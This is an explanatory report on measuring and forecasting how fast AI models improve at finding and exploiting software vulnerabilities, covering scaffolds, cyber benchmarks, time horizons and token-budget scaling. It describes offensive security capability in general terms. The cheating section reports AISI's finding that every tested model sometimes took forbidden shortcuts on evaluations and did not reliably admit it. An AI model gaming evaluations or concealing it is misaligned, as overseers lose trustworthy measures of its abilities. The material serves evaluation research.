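# Forecasting how fast AI models improve at finding software vulnerabilities

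## Software vulnerabilities, and how an AI model looks for them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to break the program's security, for instance to read private data or take over the machine it runs on. For decades people found these flaws by reading code and running specialized testing tools. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now find them too. In October 2024 a single discovery by such a model was news. In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported 948 discoveries from one run on the core of the Linux operating system. Several companies and research groups measure how fast this ability grows, and forecasts try to project which flaws models will be able to find, at what price, and by what date. These forecasts matter both to maintainers, who can repair the flaws a search finds, and to attackers,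 who can use them.

Many serious flaws come from careless handling of memory. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two researchers at Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, reprint a small test program with such a flaw. The program reserves 32 bytes of memory and copies the user's text into them without checking its length. Text that is too long runs past the end of the reserved space and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. In the test program that is only another piece of text, but in a real program it may be a record of who has logged in, or the address of the next instruction the processor will carry out. Programmers call this flaw a buffer overflow, and they can fix it by adding a line of code that compares the text's length with the available space.

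### From discovery to patch

Discovery means noticing the missing length check and seeing that input from outside can reach it. Confirmation means showing that the flaw is real, usually by feeding the program an overlong text and watching it crash. Exploitation means writing an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the flaw to do something the machine's owner did not allow. Patching means fixing the flaw, checking that the fix broke nothing else, and installing the new version on the machines that need it. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know of it, and an N-day once it has been disclosed or fixed. An N-day is still dangerous on every machine without the fix.

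A model can be much better at one of these stages than at another. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) warns against conflating discovery with exploitation. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that finding a flaw in the Firefox browser costs about a tenth as much as exploiting one. In that experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. A newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 in a rerun a month later, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The rerun shows a large improvement in exploitation, but not how much better the newer model had become at discovery.

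Many of the flaws that models report are discarded when someone checks them. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a test in which the company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects. The models returned 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behavior and flaws that no outsider could reach, which left 121 distinct issues that it still calls only potential. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model. Chance may explain part of this, but it suggests that any single model misses many of the flaws there are to find.

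The Linux run shows a further drop at the next stage. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. Each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. Because the count depends on the stage, forecasters have to specify which stage they are counting.

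### The older methods

In a manual audit, an expert reads source code and asks at each step what would happen if the input were not what the programmer expected. Auditors often start from an old flaw and look for similar ones, which they call variant analysis. Glazunov and Brand write that much of Project Zero's work still relies on manual audits and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). The work is slow, and Anthropic says many flaws go undiscovered for so long because few people have the skill to find them. DARPA (2016), the US military's research agency, called the process "effectively artisanal". Its example was Heartbleed, a flaw that was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before it was discovered in 2014. By then it had exposed an estimated half a million secure internet servers.

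A static analyzer is a program that reads code without running it. It looks for patterns that often cause bugs, or traces whether data from outside can reach a risky operation such as the unchecked copy above. It can cover code that no test reaches, but it has to approximate what will happen when the code runs, so it tends to flag safe code. Glazunov and Brand see precision as a significant reason why fuzzing became much more widely used, since a fuzzer produces an input that crashes the program, which is hard to dispute as evidence of a bug.

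Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. For a video library, the inputs might be millions of randomly generated video files. The tester writes a harness, a small piece of code that passes each input to the part of the program under test. Widely used fuzzers such as AFL also record which code each input reaches, then save the inputs that reach new code and vary them further. Testers often add AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it reads or writes memory outside the space it reserved, to detect even overflows that have no visible effects.

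Fuzzing is inexpensive and has found many flaws, but it misses those that appear only under an unlikely combination of circumstances. Carlini and colleagues describe one in FFmpeg, among the most thoroughly tested video libraries in the world, that went undetected through sixteen years of fuzzing and human review. It appears only when a single video frame consists of 65,536 separate slices, while real video uses a handful. Random files almost never meet that condition, but someone who reads the code can see that the program counts slices with one size of number and stores the count in a smaller one.

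### One AI search, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. To search for vulnerabilities, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and repeated turns. Carlini and colleagues use a simple scaffold. They put the program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment without internet access. They ask the model to rate each of the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet may get a 5. They then run separate copies of the model on different files, starting with the highest-rated, with an instruction that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

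Each copy of the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and runs the program to test it. If the program behaves correctly, the copy revises the hypothesis and tries again. It finishes by either stating that it found nothing or writing a report with instructions for reproducing the flaw. Another copy then judges whether the report is real and important enough to pursue. Human specialists check the most severe findings before Anthropic contacts the maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the planet* describes a similar process, in which judging agents remove duplicates and likely false alarms and engineers confirm the strongest findings by hand. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) summarizes the method as "Hypothesize statically, validate by execution." In 1998, the programmer who wrote it added code to the OpenBSD operating system with a flaw that Mythos Preview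 found 27 years later.

A real run is less orderly than this outline. Google Project Zero (2024) published extracts from one in which Big Sleep, an agent running on Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a flaw in the database engine SQLite. The agent received a recent change to SQLite's code and a request to look for related problems that the change had not fixed. It guessed that SQLite might mishandle certain conditions in a query, and it adapted a test that came with the change. The test failed because it needed an extension that was missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent searched the code for a built-in feature to use instead and wrote a new query around it. The query crashed SQLite, but through a slightly different flaw from the one the agent had been looking for, and the agent explained the flaw precisely only after the crash. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they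 received the report, before the flaw appeared in an official release.

The Big Sleep team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing with AFL and failed after 150 CPU-hours. The comparison is slightly unfair to fuzzing, because AFL works poorly on database queries. It varies them at random, and the program rejects most of the variants as malformed. The team thought at the time that a fuzzer built for the target would do at least as well as its agent.

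A few months earlier, Glazunov and Brand had measured how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, using CyberSecEval 2, a set of test tasks from Meta. Meta's original test gave a model the source code of a small flawed program and asked for an input that would break it, with no room to reason. Glazunov and Brand's framework Naptime, which later grew into Big Sleep, let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on its answers. On the buffer-overflow tasks, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.02 to 0.71 out of 1, with no change to the model. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 0.01 to 0.04. Smaller models had trouble chaining the tools together, and they were not told that they were looking for a vulnerability. A good scaffold therefore helps a good model more, which makes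 it hard to attribute progress to one or the other. The tasks were also artificial because every program contained a flaw, whereas Glazunov and Brand point out that much of the work in real research is finding the right place to look.

The loop needs a reliable way to tell success from failure, which Ben Asher and colleagues call a task verifier. AddressSanitizer does this very well for memory flaws, and Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason they concentrate on such flaws. No comparable tool detects when a website shows one customer another customer's invoices. Published results therefore lean towards flaws that a machine can confirm, and they may be weak evidence about other flaws. A genuine bug is also not always a vulnerability. Anthropic's 112 reports on Firefox all described real bugs, and they led to 22 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

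### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to GPT-6 Cyber

Machines searched for vulnerabilities before language models could. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* began with more than 100 teams and ended with seven machines competing in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Without human help, each machine had to find and patch flaws in custom software that nobody had analyzed before, and look for weaknesses in its opponents' systems. The winner, Mayhem, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, a technique that treats the input as an unknown, like the x in an equation, and works out which values would make the program follow a given path. Mayhem then entered a tournament against human experts. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, said beforehand that any result except last place would be a shock.

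Naptime followed in June 2024 and the SQLite discovery in October. Project Zero believed the SQLite discovery was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. Such cases became more common in 2025. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a zero-day that OpenAI's model o3 found in the Linux kernel. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports several more cases from that summer. In June the company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, after submitting over 1,000. In August Google announced that Big Sleep had found dozens of new vulnerabilities, and seven teams competed in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

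Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it at first gave the model only to selected partners and open-source developers, so that they could fix important software before similarly capable models became common. By August 21, the company was offering the successor, Mythos 5, inside a security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). OpenAI published its Linux results on November 4 and the next day, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, introduced a model trained specifically to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for this work, and that the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, forecasters have to watch general progress in AI as well as the specialized models.

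The task has become more open-ended over the decade. The machines in 2016 searched programs in which the organizers had hidden flaws. Big Sleep searched a real program, starting from a recent change. Mythos Preview got real programs and a paragraph of instructions.

### What a forecast predicts, and from what

Describing the inputs to a forecast requires a few technical terms. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Everything the model reads or writes during a search uses tokens, including code, test output and its own reasoning. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens it can use in one attempt. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. Linux has millions of lines of code and does not fit in a context window, so the scaffold or the model has to choose what to look at. Training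 compute is the computation a developer uses to train a model. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model, and people usually measure it in tokens or dollars. For example, Mythos Preview's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost Anthropic less than $20,000 in inference.

A complete forecast has roughly this form: a model available on date *t*, in a given scaffold, given *k* attempts of up to *B* tokens each, will find a vulnerability of a given kind with probability *p*. The kind matters because a missing length check in one short function is far easier to spot than a flaw that arises from how code in three files interacts. Some researchers measure this difficulty by the time a human expert would need, and define a model's time horizon as the length of the longest tasks it can manage.

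Five inputs affect *p*: tokens per attempt, the number of attempts, context length, training and calendar time. Unlike the other four, calendar time is only a proxy for other changes, such as more training compute, better methods or cheaper tokens. A trend over time holds only as long as those changes continue at the same pace.

Without this separation, a rising count is easy to misread. If a company finds three times as many flaws this year as last, its model may have improved, or the company may have paid for three times as much searching. Epoch AI raises this doubt about the discoveries that followed Mythos Preview. Counts from real software also leave out the flaws that were missed, because nobody knows how many remain in a program such as Linux. To calculate a success rate, researchers need programs whose flaws they already know.

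## How the ability to find vulnerabilities is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers compare models on the same work. Cybersecurity benchmarks differ mainly in what the model receives and what it has to produce. A model that receives only a program's source code has to discover a flaw. A model that also receives a description of the flaw, or an input that triggers it, can skip much of the discovery. Most published scores come from benchmarks that provide such help or that test exploitation, so they are weak evidence of how well models discover flaws.

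### Puzzles and simulated networks

Many early benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string. *Cybench* (2024) has 40, taken from four competitions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite with four levels of difficulty. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates the apprentice level with less than a year of experience and the expert level with ten years or more. Solving a puzzle usually requires finding a weakness and then exploiting it, and the score does not measure these two skills separately.

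AISI also runs two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out the steps of a long attack in order. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The score is the average number of steps completed, but some steps take longer than others. The best run up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 corporate steps, which would take a human expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the whole attack. The ranges test planning over a long attack more than the ability to find a subtle error in source code.

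### Benchmarks built from known flaws

Many of the vulnerabilities in the larger benchmarks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016. For each one, OSS-Fuzz keeps an input that triggers it, and the project's history contains the fix. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,507 of these vulnerabilities into tasks. The model receives the source code, typically several hundred thousand lines, and a short description of the vulnerability, which often gives its type and rough location. The model has to write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one, which confirms that it triggered the intended vulnerability.

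CyberGym can also run without the description. GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 9% of the tasks with it and 3.5% without it. The 3.5% figure is a strict measure of discovery, because a model that found a different genuine flaw would usually get no credit. Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues counted 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired version. These inputs exposed either a different flaw or an incomplete repair, and a few led to previously unreported vulnerabilities.

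*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 40 critical flaws in web applications. The model attacks a running website and succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals, such as reading a protected database or logging in as the administrator. It gets the public description of the flaw in the one-day setting but not in the zero-day setting. OpenAI reports zero-day results on 34 of the 40 applications and withholds the source code from the model, so the model has to find each flaw by probing the website from outside.

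Two benchmarks from May 2026 test whether models can exploit flaws that have already been found. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models 898 flaws, each with a description and an input that triggers it. The model had two hours to run code with privileges it should not have. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gave models the patch as well. It scores 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty line to running any code the attacker likes. Lee and Brumley object that pass-or-fail scoring groups a model that can only crash a program with one that can take it over. The finer scale also helps forecasting because it shows progress before the first complete exploit.

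### Discovery in source code

In June 2026 Epoch AI concluded that no benchmark of finding vulnerabilities in source code still had room to measure improvement. The closest to an exception was a private test that Anthropic builds from OSS-Fuzz projects. In one round that Anthropic describes, each model got one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input. Each run was scored by the worst crash the model caused, from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 in about 100. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at those two levels and reached level 5 on ten programs.

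For a later round, Epoch AI quotes crash rates of 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 80% for Mythos 5. The 595 crashes in the earlier round amount to less than 9% of the entry points, so the two rounds must have used different targets or rules, and their results can't be treated as one trend. The test does separate finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but was well behind it at exploiting them. A forecaster with only the exploitation scores would have underrated Opus 5's ability to find vulnerabilities.

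Epoch AI's conclusion was already becoming outdated. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, gives a model a project's source code and tools but no hints. The model has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and repair it without breaking the project's own tests. When Claude Opus 4.5 received the triggering input and crash report, it repaired 82.3% of the flaws. When it had to find a flaw first, it triggered a crash in only 24.9% of the tasks, so finding flaws limited it more than repairing them. On a larger set of 920 tasks, the newer GPT-5.4 triggered a crash in 67.9%.

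The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a discovery. GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of the tasks, but its repair also removed the flaw listed in the answer key in only 22.2%. The higher figure may be partly due to easy flaws, since a program with many of them gives a model many chances to find one. The lower figure leaves out real discoveries of other flaws. The higher figure suits forecasts of whether a model will find any vulnerability in a program, and the lower one suits forecasts of whether it will find a particular vulnerability.

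Exploitation benchmarks also provide some incidental evidence of how well models find flaws. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden string in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one provided. GPT-5.5 used a different flaw in 90 of its 210 successful tasks. Usually the model had come across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one provided. Sometimes it found the provided flaw useless and searched the program for another.

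Almost all of these tests rely on crashes, which occur mainly with memory flaws. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests 13 Android apps with 495 automatic checks of what each app has to guarantee, for example that no other app can change the location a phone reports to a home-automation system that unlocks the front door. The best agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, violated at least one guarantee in 53.8% of the apps when it could install a malicious app on the phone, and in 16.7% when it had only an ordinary user account on the app's server. None of the 80 successful malicious-app runs set off the general checks, such as the one for crashes, so a benchmark that looked only for crashes would have scored all 80 as failures.

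More discovery tests followed in September and October 2026. *CWE-bench* (2026) has 250 auditing and repair tasks with flaws inserted into real projects, and *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) covers errors in an application's business rules. *SWE-Test* (2026) requires models to find an input that reaches a given branch of a program, so that researchers can score code comprehension separately from learning by trial and error. These benchmarks are too new to show a trend, which requires results from several generations of models on the same test.

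The table shows Mythos Preview's results on six tests. The first and third scores come from *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's results, and the second comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The other three come from the ExploitGym and ExploitBench papers and Epoch AI.

| Test | What the model starts with | What counts as success | Mythos Preview |
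|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A security puzzle | Retrieving a hidden string | 100% of 35 tasks |
| AISI's corporate range | Access to one part of a simulated network | Completing all 32 steps | 6 of 10 attempts |
| CyberGym | Source code and a description of the flaw | Crashing the old version but not the repaired one | 83% of 1,507 tasks |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description and a triggering input | Running unauthorized code through that flaw | 157 of 898 tasks |
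| ExploitBench | Source code, a description and the patch | Running any code (the top of the scale) | 18 of 41 flaws |
| Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, later round | A program with no flaw pointed out | Causing a crash | 76.7% |

### The time horizon

A percentage depends on how hard the tasks happen to be. AISI therefore converts its capture-the-flag results into time horizons, each tied to a stated chance of success, such as 50% or 80%. The lengths are in human expert time, and the model itself may take much less or more. The usual way to estimate a horizon is to fit a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures:

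P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)))

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, and h₅₀ is the 50% horizon. When t equals h₅₀, the exponent is zero and P is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The slope b determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 to 20 minutes changes the exponent by the same amount as going from 4 to 8 hours.

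The 80% horizon is the task length at which P = 0.8. If that length is x doublings below h₅₀, then 1 + exp(−bx) = 1/0.8 = 1.25, so exp(−bx) = 0.25 and x = ln 4 / b, or about 1.39/b. If b is 0.7, the 80% horizon is 1.98 doublings below h₅₀, or about a quarter of its length. With this slope, halving a task's length roughly doubles the odds of success, so they rise from 1 to 1 at h₅₀ to 2 to 1 at half that length and 4 to 1, which is 80%, at a quarter.

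AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, depends on b, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. If b were 0.7, the 50% horizon would be about an hour. If b were 0.35, it would be more than four hours. Two reports can therefore give very different horizons for the same model and both be correct, if one uses the 50% horizon and the other the 80% horizon. If b is the same for all models, the two horizons grow at the same rate, and a forecaster can use either to estimate a doubling time.

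### One scale for many tests

AISI can run every model on its own tasks, but Epoch AI had to work with scores that different developers had published on different benchmarks. It combined about fifteen of these benchmarks into an index called the Cyber-ECI. Indexes of this kind usually borrow a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Each model gets an ability A, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope s. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1/(1 + exp(−s(A − D))). A computer then looks for the values of A, D and s that best fit all the known scores.

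Models that took more than one test link the tests together. Suppose s is 1 for both an easy test and a hard test. On the easy test, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88%, which puts Y two units above X. On the hard test, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%, which puts Z one unit above Y. So Z is three units above X, although the two never took the same test. The units have no meaning of their own, so Epoch AI interprets them by comparing each model with the trend over time.

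The index has to allow for impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of their flaws can give an attacker control. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, which raises Mythos Preview's result from 17.5% to 27%. It says any cap of 50% or more leads to similar conclusions. For CyberGym, it uses a cap of 95% because about one in twenty descriptions is too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects even that cap is too high.

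The method assumes that one underlying ability explains all the scores. Claude Opus 5 is a counterexample, because it is strong at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them. Most of the tests in the Cyber-ECI measure exploitation, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so a jump in the index is not evidence of an equal jump in the ability to find flaws.

### Human times and saturated tests

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. If all these times were double their true values, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that differ between short and long tasks are worse because they change the doubling time. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and these have few timed baselines.

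The best models also solve nearly all of those six. Mythos Preview completed every one on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed its token limit. If a model never fails, a longer horizon always fits the data better, so the estimate has no upper limit. AISI's longest task is 12 hours, so its suite cannot distinguish a model that can manage 20-hour tasks from one that can manage 200-hour tasks. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens partly to keep the horizon measurable, although this understates what the models can do.

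Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. Anthropic has stopped running Cybench for this reason. A saturated test can make two unequal models look alike, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why some observers considered GPT-5.5 the equal of Mythos Preview. It can also make progress seem to slow when models are improving as fast as before.

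### Faulty tasks, memorized answers and missing defenses

Scores can rise for reasons other than skill. On the first version of CVE-Bench, the best result without a description of the vulnerability was 10% in March 2025, and OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. *CyberEvolver* (2026) points out that a later audit found faults in the original scoring, which CVE-Bench's creators corrected in version 2. The rise surely includes real progress, but results on the first version cannot show exactly how much.

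Testing on old vulnerabilities also risks contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the answers in its training data. The usual check compares a model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ends. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones. In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% and 13.0%. Neither gap is statistically significant, and both papers conclude that memorization has little effect. That conclusion is a little too confident, because both gaps go in the direction that memorization would produce, and the 142 newer flaws in CyberGym are too few to rule out a moderate effect. However, Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both groups, with 19.4% and 18.8%. *Code-Augur* (2026) reduces the risk of contamination with a rotating set of recently disclosed flaws.

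Several tests also leave out the defenses an attacker would face. AISI's ranges simulate small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access. The main ExploitGym results come from programs with standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched them on and repeated the solved tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. These omissions inflate predictions of successful attacks, but they matter less for discovery, because a flaw is in the source code whether or not anyone is defending the network.

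Refusals lower scores. In MobileCybench, Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs, even though Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's special access for security work. OpenAI's default filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for ExploitGym under the standard instructions, and its 120 successes came with the filters off. Forecasters need the results without filters if they want to know what a model can do rather than what its developer lets the public do with it.

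### Cheating

In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, such as looking up a solution online. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures because the AI model that AISI used to detect attempts may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often.

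A successful cheat counts as a solved task unless someone notices it. This would distort results most on the hardest tasks, where a few extra successes can lengthen a time horizon considerably. Asking the model afterwards helps little, because models did not reliably admit cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI has people read the transcripts behind its published results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in them. Such checks slow evaluations down and do not always make the results reliable. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for software engineering.

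## How success rises with the token budget

Models succeed more often at cybersecurity tasks when they can spend more tokens, but each further gain costs more than the one before. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that every doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula:

success rate = a + b log₂(budget)

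The slope b is the number of points gained each time the budget doubles, and a sets the height of the line. Researchers call this pattern log-linear because the results form a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points from a 25-fold increase in budget (4.64 doublings), or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the gain per doubling stayed constant, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At 25 times those prices, a single attempt would cost about $250 on average and up to $1,500.

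The line can't hold at every budget, because with these numbers it reaches 0% at about 1 million tokens and 100% at about 410 billion. A real curve has to flatten towards both ends. Other curves also fit AISI's two points, at 2 million and 50 million tokens. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, describes a power law as the other common pattern, in which every doubling of the budget multiplies the score by the same factor. A power law through the two points reaches 55% at about 150 million tokens. A logistic curve, the S-shaped kind used for time horizons, reaches it at about 250 million. Across the three curves, estimates of the budget needed for the next 25 points differ by a factor of eight. A forecaster therefore needs results at many budgets, and should be wary of extrapolating far beyond the largest one tested.

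One would expect a straight line if the tasks in a test vary widely in how many tokens they need. Suppose a test has ten tasks that need 1 to 2 million tokens, ten that need 2 to 4 million, ten that need 4 to 8 million, and so on. Each doubling of the budget then lets the model solve ten more tasks. The slope therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model, so a slope measured on security puzzles may not apply to a search for flaws in Linux.

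### The evidence from security tasks

For the March 2026 study, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models. Each ran part of its own private set of tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both summarized the older parts of long runs so the model could continue past its context window.

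With earlier models, AISI writes, larger budgets mostly raised costs because the models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI says its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small for precise success rates. It also can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the models.

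AISI's study of its two cyber ranges compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance again rose log-linearly with the token budget, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps in the corporate attack with 10 million tokens, so a 59% gain would bring it to about 15.6. Getting this gain takes no special skill, only the money for more tokens. Better models made a larger difference. GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps with the same 10 million tokens, so eighteen months of progress in models multiplied the result by almost six, compared with at most 1.6 for ten times the tokens.

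McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which covers seven benchmarks, two of them in security. For 71 capture-the-flag tasks, they used AISI's results for ten models, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. They plotted each model's success rate against the token budget by recording how many tokens an attempt had used when it first succeeded. All ten curves were still rising at 50 million tokens.

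McFadyen and colleagues set a low bar for counting a curve as "still rising". Its slope at the end must be at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the last doubling, from 25 million to 50 million. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, two late successes out of 355 attempts are enough. The result shows that the models had not completely stopped improving, but not that large gains remained.

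All three studies also come from AISI and share some tasks and data, so they do not independently confirm one another. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) provides a check from outside AISI. It tested models on 39 Cybench puzzles with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then calculated what the scores would have been if every attempt had stopped at $0.80. The higher limit raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 55.6% to 74.4% and that of the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash from 76.1% to 86.3%. GPT-5.5's score rose only from 91.5% to 94.0%, because it had already solved most of the puzzles for less than $0.80. A small gain from extra spending can therefore mean either that a model is too weak to benefit or that it already solves most of the tasks at the lower limit.

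Calculating low-budget scores from long runs, as Kassianik and McFadyen did, may exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget. METR points out that someone who expects to work for a day chooses a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a week. The agents in the Cybench experiment did not know their budgets. If they had known they had only $0.80, they might have tried the quickest approach first and scored higher.

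### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues separately measure three ways a newer model can beat an older one. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve, meaning it succeeds in at least two of five attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, reach, reliability and efficiency all improved between the oldest model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, and the newest, Mythos Preview from April 2026. The estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points. The success rate on tasks within reach rose by about 22 points, and the number of output tokens per solution fell to about a quarter. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress across all their benchmarks came mainly from reach and reliability. That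 is less true of the capture-the-flag tasks, where efficiency improved more than on any other benchmark.

A forecaster cannot treat better models and larger budgets as interchangeable, because newer models have greater reach and solve tasks that older ones may not solve at any practical budget. If only efficiency had improved, an older model with four times the tokens would match a newer one, and the newer model's curve would sit two doublings to the left.

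The slope also varies by model. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models gained more from each increase in tokens, and the ranking of the ten models by slope almost matched their order of release. A slope measured on last year's models will therefore probably understate how much this year's models gain from a larger budget. These are average trends, however, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

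### The cost of a success

A higher success rate can cost more than it is worth. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one of Irregular's challenges, involving a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. In another, which required moving between machines on a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success.

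Irregular argues that such tasks should count as practically solved because many attackers could afford these sums. It makes an exception for attacks on a live system where one failure would alert the defenders. This matters less for vulnerability discovery, since anyone with a copy of the program can search it repeatedly without the maintainers noticing.

Failed runs make up most of the cost. In the $965 challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average because the model stopped once it reached the goal, while many failed runs continued to the 1,000-turn limit. A lower limit would probably have saved more on failed runs than it lost in successes.

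AISI and Irregular measured how the cost per success changes with the token budget on their harder tasks. With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, but eventually rises again because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.
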